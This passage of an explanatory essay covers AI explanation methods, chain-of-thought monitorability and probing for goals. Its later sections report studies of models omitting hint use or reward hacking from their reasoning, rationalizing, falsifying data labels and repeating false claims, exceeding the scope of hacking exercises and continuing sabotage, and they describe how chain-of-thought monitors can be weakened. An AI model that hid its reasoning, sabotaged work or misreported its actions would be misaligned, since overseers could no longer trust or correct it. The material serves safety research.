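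Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same maps. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Maps from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. Someone judging the maps by eye could have accepted them as explanations of a working model.

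*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified test. A failure on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about others. More fundamentally, researchers rarely know what the correct map would be. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes the same point about attribution methods in general and responds with "unit tests", small cases where researchers know in advance what a good method should find.

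Saliency maps are harder to interpret for agents, because researchers use them to make claims about strategies that unfold over many steps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own:

- In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the tunnel.
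- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score on the screen. Changing the displayed score harmed the agent's play to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up as they came closer to the player. Measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and brightness.

The Breakout test compared saliency maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels. It does show that a tunnel appearing bright on the map is poor evidence for that goal. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the game.

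### Why some attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with the two robots is much more general. The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

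Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. She sees only the attribution for income and uses any rule she likes to decide. Let p be the probability that she is right, in the worst case, if the score would rise, and q the same probability if it would fall. Then:

p + q ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives p = q = 0.5. The proof works because these attributions also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from her own case. However the model behaves near her income, changing its behavior elsewhere can give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore give her the same attribution but respond to a raise in opposite ways.

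The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to allow these adjustments. Neural networks usually qualify, but linear models do not. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so explanation methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling which way to change an input and at finding inputs that the model ignored. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did better on data in tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The researchers suggest the more direct approach of changing the input many times and recording what the model does.

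### What recent work adds

In a November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation lets someone rule out about a model's other predictions. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP rules out nothing. Given any finite random sample of other cases, and any predictions that a tree with the same output could make on them, some tree makes those predictions and has the same SHAP values. If the user knows that the tree's depth is limited, the explanation does rule out some possibilities. Gradients are informative only if they can't change arbitrarily fast from one input to the next, and weak counterfactuals only if the model is sufficiently simple or smooth. These proofs cover tabular data, not text or images, but they suggest that explanations help most with models that people already know to be simple.

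Tests of faithfulness can also contradict one another, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One common test, *comprehensiveness*, removes the inputs named in the explanation and checks that the output falls. Another, *sufficiency*, keeps only those inputs and checks that the output doesn't fall. If removing an input means setting it to 0, the explanation "it moved because the gate was closed" passes the first test and fails the second for the AND robot, and does the reverse for the OR robot.

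Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which test to use, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. An inspector who needs the robot to stop when the gate opens should care about comprehensiveness. The researchers' own example is the notice that US lenders must send rejected applicants, giving the "principal reasons" for the decision. They examined one bank's proposed method for choosing these reasons and found that the purpose of the notice supported some of its choices but didn't determine others.

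Explanations may also change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses two strongly correlated inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. Training can lead the model to rely more on either one, so the "most important" input may switch when only the random starting point changes. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can match each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This gives a more stable account of the data, but the average may not describe the one model that assessed a rejected applicant.

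Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered each of 116 internal features of a model and compared the effect with the feature's SHAP score. The size of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26), but the scores gave almost no indication of the effects' direction (−0.05). The weights of a simple linear probe indicated direction better (0.41).

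### Summaries of a whole policy

Some methods try to explain everything an agent does instead of a single decision. *TripleTree* (2020) describes an agent's behavior with a decision tree, built without access to the agent's internals. A reader can follow the branches to see what the agent tends to do in each kind of situation. The tree comes closer to the policy than an attribution does, but it is still an imitation.

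In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) argues that researchers who build such trees often confuse two projects. The first is to build a readable agent that performs well. Researchers use the original agent as a teacher and can discard it afterwards, as Rudin would recommend for high-stakes decisions. The second is to understand the original agent, which they will keep using, so the tree should reproduce its flaws. If the tree avoids a crash that the original would have caused, it performs better but misrepresents the original.

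A copy that almost always chooses the same action as the original can still perform worse than another copy. Bewley describes decision trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees had an accuracy above 99.9% on new data, but medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One reason is that a single different action can take the copy into a situation that the original would never have reached, where the copy's next action may be worse.

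A figure for how well a decision tree matches an agent means little unless readers know which situations the researchers tested. They might test the situations the agent meets when it acts, the ones the tree meets when it acts instead, or a few especially important ones, and each choice can give a different figure. A tree that matches the agent in nearly every ordinary situation can still be wrong about the rare one in which the agent would do something dangerous.

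Summaries of language-model agents face a similar problem. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent based on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. A second model read the logs and marked problems, such as losing track of the task's state. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with that problem and 73.5% of those without it. The researchers then trained a small model to predict success from these marks and used SHAP to explain its predictions. This showed which problems were associated with failure across the runs, but it did not explain the agent's choices, and only the logs could show where a particular run had gone wrong.

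*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) ranks the earlier parts of an agent's run by how much each contributed to a later action. It notes that researchers have had no consistent way to compare methods for doing this, and proposes a benchmark with labeled answers.

### Correcting the observer's model

Planning researchers see a different purpose for explanations. A plan may puzzle an observer because the observer model contains a mistake, which the agent can correct. Sreedharan and colleagues call this correction *model reconciliation*.

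The agent compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the observer's model and lists the differences. It then searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the observer's eyes:

cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest possible cost in the corrected model

The observer expects the robot whose arm sticks out to reach B in seven moves, but it takes nine. The observer's model differs from the robot's in three ways: the observer doesn't know about the arm, thinks the battery is full when it is half empty, and doesn't know about a new lamp in another room. Only the arm rules out the direct route, so the robot mentions the arm and leaves out the rest. Once the observer's model includes the arm, nine moves is the minimum and the detour makes sense.

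Unlike an attribution, this explanation is tailored to what a particular person doesn't know. But it assumes that B is the goal and shows only that the detour is the best way to get there. Suppose the robot also has the goal of photographing a desk, and the detour happens to pass it. The robot would take the same route and could give the same explanation, and everything it said about its arm would be true.

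Sreedharan and colleagues write that an explanation can correct an observer's beliefs about the agent's goals. But the agent is the one stating the goal, so the observer needs other evidence to check it. They also point out that an agent can use the same methods to lie, by giving the observer a false model in which the agent's plan looks sensible.

Model reconciliation is easiest for agents that plan from an explicit list of facts and rules. A neural network may have no such list to compare with the observer's beliefs. Someone would first have to translate its internal representations into words people use, and the explanation could be only as faithful as that translation.

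### When post-hoc explanations help

Post-hoc explanations can still reveal *spurious cues*, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the data but have nothing to do with the task. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist discussions with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not appear elsewhere. The accuracy figure could not have revealed this, because the test messages had the same quirk.

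The explanation doesn't have to be fully reliable to be useful here. Once it makes a developer suspicious of certain words, the developer can remove them and run the model again. Even a rough explanation might lead someone to try an experiment they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, such as moving the coin in CoinRun. Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may not matter much for debugging, where a misleading explanation mostly wastes some of the developer's time. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to rely on the explanation itself.

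Someone who wants to contest a decision falls between these cases. A counterfactual gives a rejected applicant a claim she can check, if the lender lets her resubmit with the new figure. An attribution of 0.4 to income gives her nothing comparable to test. But a single decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which one to send. The lender could tell her to earn more when correcting an error in her file would also have been enough.

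## Does a model's written reasoning show what it computes?

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who can read it has an account written before the decision, which a rejected loan applicant rarely gets. Suppose a language model steering the agent on the grid writes "B is up and to the right, so I should step right", and the agent then steps right.

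That sentence is at least part of the model's output, just as the step is, and an observer can use it to predict what the agent will do next. This works as long as sentences of that kind reliably accompany certain actions, whatever the link between them. Such predictions can be enough for a *monitor*, a person or second model that checks an agent for signs of misbehavior.

The sentence also reads like an explanation, but it is a faithful one only if it names what caused the step. If the agent would have stepped right wherever B was, the sentence only justifies the step, even though the model wrote it before the agent moved.

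Some readers go further and treat the text as a record of the computation. They are right only if the model located B, worked out the direction and chose the step, roughly as written. This condition is the hardest to meet, because a large model performs billions of calculations for each word and the text shows almost none of them.

### When the text carries the computation

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, then adds that token to its input before the next pass. A calculation with too many successive steps can't finish in one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

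On an open grid, a model can probably choose its first step in a single pass. In a large maze, it may need to list the corridors it has already tried, and it would get lost if someone deleted the list. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) describes text like this list as computation and uses "rationalization" for text that justifies an answer the model reached another way.

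Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

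A model's written reasoning can leave out its goal even when the model needs the text to do the computation. The model in the maze has to write down corridors to find its way to B, but it doesn't have to write down why it is going there. A monitor reading the list can learn that the model is planning a route to B before it moves, but still has to infer the reason, much as someone watching the moves would.

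### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran an influential version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. Others gave the models information they shouldn't have used, such as an answer in the grading code. The researchers took the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have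 happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the leaked grading code, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two question sets. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, at about 2,060 tokens against 1,440, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

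Chen and colleagues also tried to improve faithfulness by training a model on difficult problems and rewarding only correct answers. Faithfulness rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, they rewarded models for following planted hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions. In most of the settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating in those settings.

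These low scores come from simple hints, so they are weak evidence that monitoring would miss plans too complicated to form in one pass. A model can pick up "the professor says A" in one pass without writing it down. When Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made hints that took several steps to use, the models wrote out the steps, and a monitor could see that the models were using the hints.

The test has another weakness when applied to goals. It relies on comparing a model's answers to a question with and without a hint that researchers added. Researchers can't make that comparison for a goal the model picked up in training, because no version of the question removes the goal. A model might acknowledge every hint in a test and still not mention such a goal.

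### The dispute over reading the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), more than 40 researchers from the leading AI companies, the British government and several universities defended monitoring models' written reasoning. They give two reasons to expect the text to expose some misbehavior: a model has to reason in writing on hard enough tasks, and it may do so on easier ones out of a habit acquired in training. Only the first reason offers much protection against a model that would prefer to hide something.

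Korbak and colleagues say the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning is fragile. Further training could make the text drift away from ordinary language, especially if developers reward only the final result. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may make the text less revealing. New designs might also let models reason at length in their activations without writing it out. The researchers therefore ask developers to measure how well monitors work on each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

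In the same year, Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models. In one of their counterexamples, a model writes 16 for the longest side of a triangle, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. Something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13. They suggest that this happens because a network processes information along many paths at once, while written reasoning is a single sequence of steps. They want researchers to keep using written reasoning, but to check it with interventions before treating it as an explanation.

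Subbarao Kambhampati, who also co-wrote much of the planning research on explicable robots, objects to calling a model's intermediate text "thought". *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, cites experiments in which small networks learned to solve mazes. Some networks trained on accurate records of a search program's steps, while others trained on records from different mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. The second group solved mazes about as well as the first, and sometimes better. Writing intermediate text can therefore improve a model's answers even if the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

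This rules out the common argument that the words must be accurate because models do better when they write them. But it doesn't show that the words are meaningless in large models. The networks in the maze experiments learned only from mazes and search records, whereas a large language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which words have their usual meanings. Researchers would have to measure whether the words keep those meanings after later training, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.

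The two sides also hold the written reasoning to different standards. Korbak and colleagues need it to give a monitor useful warning often enough to be worth reading, and they accept that it will sometimes fail. Barez and colleagues ask whether a doctor or a judge could rely on it as the reason for a decision. A text could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

### How monitorable are the models of 2026?

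OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with the model in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests work by having Astra perform a task and then asking a monitor, here GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about what it did. A separate grader supplies the right answer. The questions are of three kinds:

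- In *intervention* tests, the researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer.
- In *process* tests, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In *outcome* tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

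The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

Suppose a hint changed the answer in 50 runs and made no difference in another 50. A monitor that flags 40 of the first 50 and clears 45 of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all 50 runs where the hint changed the answer but clears none of the others, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

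OpenAI also varied what the monitor could see. In each case, it had the model's input as well.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing or almost nothing before it acts. When the researchers compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed. Monitors still did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions.

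The length of a model's reasoning doesn't explain all of the results. On the Patient Opinion health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds Astra gave in its reasoning seemed independent of the change. This is rationalization as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues describe it, and Astra still did it when it wrote at length. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so a reader could have learned more from Astra's answers than from its reasoning.

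On coding tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as an ordinary way to organize code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence that Astra was hiding anything, but such wording makes the text less useful to a monitor.

Some of the differences between the two models come from the monitor's errors. On one test of whether a model asks for permission, Astra scored better mostly because the monitor misread two of Sol's runs. Sol was also the monitor throughout, and it might read its own style of reasoning better than Astra's. The overall decline is more credible than the result of any single test.

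### What a model can do without writing

The case for monitoring hard tasks depends on how much a model can do in a single pass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for Astra by having it answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. AISI then estimated the model's *time horizon*, which is how long people would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

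Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. OpenAI found a similar increase in its own tests, including on tasks where the model had to give a number immediately and so couldn't write its working in the answer. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning turned off, but Astra sometimes writes almost nothing even when reasoning is on.

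These results still allow for the argument that long calculations have to go through the text, but they raise the length at which it starts to apply. If a model can do half an hour's worth of mathematics in one pass, it could also make a fairly complicated choice before it writes anything. Mathematics problems are a rough guide to this, though, since choosing how to act in a large software project may depend on many facts that the model has to look up first.

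AISI also tested whether the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. Astra did so in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, although both did worse over longer stretches. If a model can shape its written reasoning at will, that reasoning is weaker evidence of what it computes. Korbak and colleagues had worried about developers rewarding good-looking reasoning and about new model designs. OpenAI is fairly confident that neither caused this change. It found that as models got better at shaping their reasoning, they also got better at doing without it, but it is still investigating why.

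Written reasoning can also be hard to read or unavailable. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. Outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning, and on long simulated hacking tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Monitoring that uses summaries relies on both the original reasoning and the process that summarized it.

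Even a clear statement in the reasoning may not predict what a model will do. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and examined a group of runs in which it was likely to go beyond its assignment. The model considered the assignment's limits in its reasoning in all of these runs, but still often attacked targets outside them. It also frequently wrote that the setting might be a simulation, so it's hard to know how it would behave with real targets.

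OpenAI released Astra because it was more likely than Sol to respect security limits in other tests, and because the company regards good training as its main protection. The company says it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit, which it doesn't publish, without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. One option is to monitor activations, which some researchers are trying to translate into text.

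Anthropic has similar concerns, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, assesses "opaque reasoning" as one of the model's capabilities. In one test, which *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a partly finished task whose earlier steps had already undermined some research in small ways. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than Opus 4.6's to conflict with its own reasoning.

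This is a mismatch between what the model wrote while working and what it presented to others. It supports reading the reasoning, because a monitor that saw only the outputs would have missed what the reasoning revealed. The test can't show whether the reasoning matched the computation. A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, and according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looks for this in the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2.

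### Asking the model afterwards

An overseer can also ask a model why it did something. The answer, called a *self-report*, is less directly connected to the decision than the written reasoning is, because the model writes it later, in response to the question.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but the network hadn't used it. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

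A model's self-reports sometimes reflect its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activations for a concept into a model while it was processing something unrelated, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey could tell correct reports from false ones because he knew which concept he had inserted. Without such a check, an overseer can't tell whether a model's description of its internal state is correct.

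Honesty is a separate problem from self-knowledge. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI, it did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. But when the testers asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them. The testers could catch this because the true labels were on record.

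OpenAI suggests that "confessions" could supplement monitoring. After finishing a task, a model must disclose in a separate report whether it broke any instructions. Developers can train for accurate confessions when they already know what the model did, and then hope that the model is also accurate in cases they can't check. Reports about actions are the easiest to verify. Developers can use a log to check whether an agent picked up a key, but not whether it did so because it wanted to open a door.

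## When does something found inside a model count as its goal?

Someone with white-box access to a model can look in its activations for a represented goal instead of asking the model for its reasons. A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the agent toward it. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the outcome, but only an intervention can show that the agent uses that information.

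### Reading and editing activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For an agent on the grid that may be heading for A or B:

P(B | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The analyst records activations from many runs in which she knows where the agent went, and adjusts w and b until the probe gives the right answers. She then tests the probe on new runs. Suppose h contains only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. The total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the probability of B is 0.92.

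Nonlinear probes can find information that a weighted sum misses, but they are also more capable of computing the answer themselves. Even careful analysts can find meaningless patterns. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs' emotional content. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, and even some methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

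An analyst can intervene on activations in several ways:

- *Ablation* removes information. If u is a direction of length 1 that separates A from B, the analyst replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which leaves nothing along that direction.
- *Steering* adds a vector, so that h becomes h + αv. The vector v is often the average activations from runs to A minus the average from runs to B, and α sets the strength.
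- *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. The effect on a left turn is P(left | patched) − P(left | unpatched).

In the example with two numbers, the analyst could steer the agent toward A by subtracting the probe's weights from h. This gives −0.5 and 1.5, and the probe's probability of B falls to 0.08. The evidence about the agent's goal comes from what it does after the edit, because the drop in probability is only arithmetic. She chose the edit to change the probe's output.

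If the agent turns left after the edit, the edited activations affect its moves. But the edit may have changed only that move and not the goal, in which case the agent may walk into the first wall it meets. An agent whose goal has changed from B to A should find its way to A around walls that were never on its route to B. The experiment in which a model wrote the same operation in a different programming language was useful in the same way, because the transplanted state produced the same result through different code.

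### Finding features without choosing them first

Probes and steering vectors require the analyst to decide what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are meant to list candidates without the analyst choosing them first. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns h into a longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

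f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If training succeeds, only a few entries of f are active for any given token, and each corresponds to a direction in h. The analyst then looks at the text that activates a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "keys" or "being tested". Van Duijn and colleagues also describe *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output from its input, so their features describe what the layer computes as well as what it stores.

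The names are hypotheses, because a feature that responds to keys on the page might have no effect on whether the agent goes to get one. Training may also split one concept across several features, and features that rarely activate are hard to interpret. Some researchers doubt that the extra step is always necessary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's work suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one test, removing 92% of the neuron activations, starting with the weakest, raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

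### Three levels of evidence

Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence about what goes on in a model into behavioral, representational and mechanistic levels, which they illustrate with a test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A model that says Maxi will look in the blue cupboard passes the test, but it may have seen the story before. If a probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it is, the model represents the distinction the test depends on. If an analyst then changes the encoded belief to "green" and the model answers "green", the model probably uses that representation.

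The same scheme works for an agent bound for B:

| Level | What the researcher does | Result that supports B as the goal | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Moves B | The agent follows it | Another goal may predict the same moves |
| Representational | Trains a probe on the activations | The probe recovers B's position wherever B is | The agent may not use this information |
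| Mechanistic | Edits the encoded position | The agent finds its way to the new place | The agent may have other goals that the edit did not touch |

Van Duijn and colleagues reviewed the evidence for several abilities and found that most of it was behavioral. For language models on their own, the best internal evidence concerned representations of the outside world and came only from narrow settings such as board games. For language-model agents, representational and mechanistic evidence was mostly missing.

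### A language model looks for a square

Arghal and colleagues provide some of the missing representational evidence. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, which received each grid as text, with one token per cell, and had to reach the goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells.

The model's behavior gave some reason to attribute this goal to it. The researchers reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the starting point with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

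However, when there was no door to open, most of the model's mistaken moves were toward the useless key. Fewer than 3% of its moves were mistaken, so the key's effect was weak. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when it has another task.

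They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Given these activations and the coordinates of one cell, a probe had to label the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

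The nonlinear probe correctly labeled the goal's cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid. But it also labeled neighboring cells as the goal, and it often missed walls. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two moves from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, while information about the next move became easier to read. To measure this, the researchers trained another probe to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier predictions:

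| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the probe was reading the moves from the model rather than solving the maze itself. But by the end of its reasoning, the model had nearly always settled on its next move, so a perfect probe would have predicted that move with close to 100% accuracy.

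Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's moves made sense given its own imprecise map of the grid. They worked out the best moves on each reconstructed grid, and 82.5% of the model's actual moves were among them. On average, 57.9% of its mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed one. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than from not pursuing the goal.

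This is a reasonable way to tell inability from indifference, but the evidence for it is modest. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to a target, so some mistakes will fit an imprecise map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, at about 87%. The reconstructed maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also lets more moves count as correct.

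It is harder still to show that the model uses the map to pursue the goal. The prompt tells the model which square to reach, and the probe finds that square in much the same way as it finds the agent. The model could therefore represent the square's location without that representation functioning as a goal. To test this, the researchers patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

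Replacing everything the model has computed about the cells of a grid is similar to showing it another grid. Arghal and colleagues accept that they haven't established a causal link. The model may store the information in several places, so that editing one of them isn't enough. The map probes also had no label for the key, so they can't show whether the model represented it as something to collect.

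### Networks with a target that researchers could move

Researchers have come closest to locating a goal in much smaller networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that steered a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went, including sending it to places with no cheese.

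This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the edited state represented a location and the mouse went there. But it didn't fully explain the network's goals. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes headed for that corner instead of the cheese. Turner and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals that depended on the situation, and that it represented the cheese redundantly in many places. An analyst who had found only the cheese channels might have mistaken reaching the cheese for the network's only goal.

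Researchers have also found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning program. For each square, they used probes to read how the agent expected to move and push boxes later. They could change what the agent did by changing the representations the probes had identified. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also controlled a similar network's later actions with edits based on their own probes.

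An agent can change its plan without changing its goal. If an edit makes the agent push a box along a different route to the same marked square, only its plan has changed. To locate the goal, researchers would need to find a state that makes the agent plan for a different outcome. The maze experiment came closer to this because the cheese channels specified a destination and the network still worked out the route.

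In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) address the more general question of whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many simple rewards, and they tested this definition in small artificial environments. An analyst could use such a measure to judge whether a search for a represented goal is worthwhile. But it measures only the policy, so she couldn't use it to identify which internal state to edit, and an agent with only a well-trained habit might also score highly.

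### Why a working agent is harder to study

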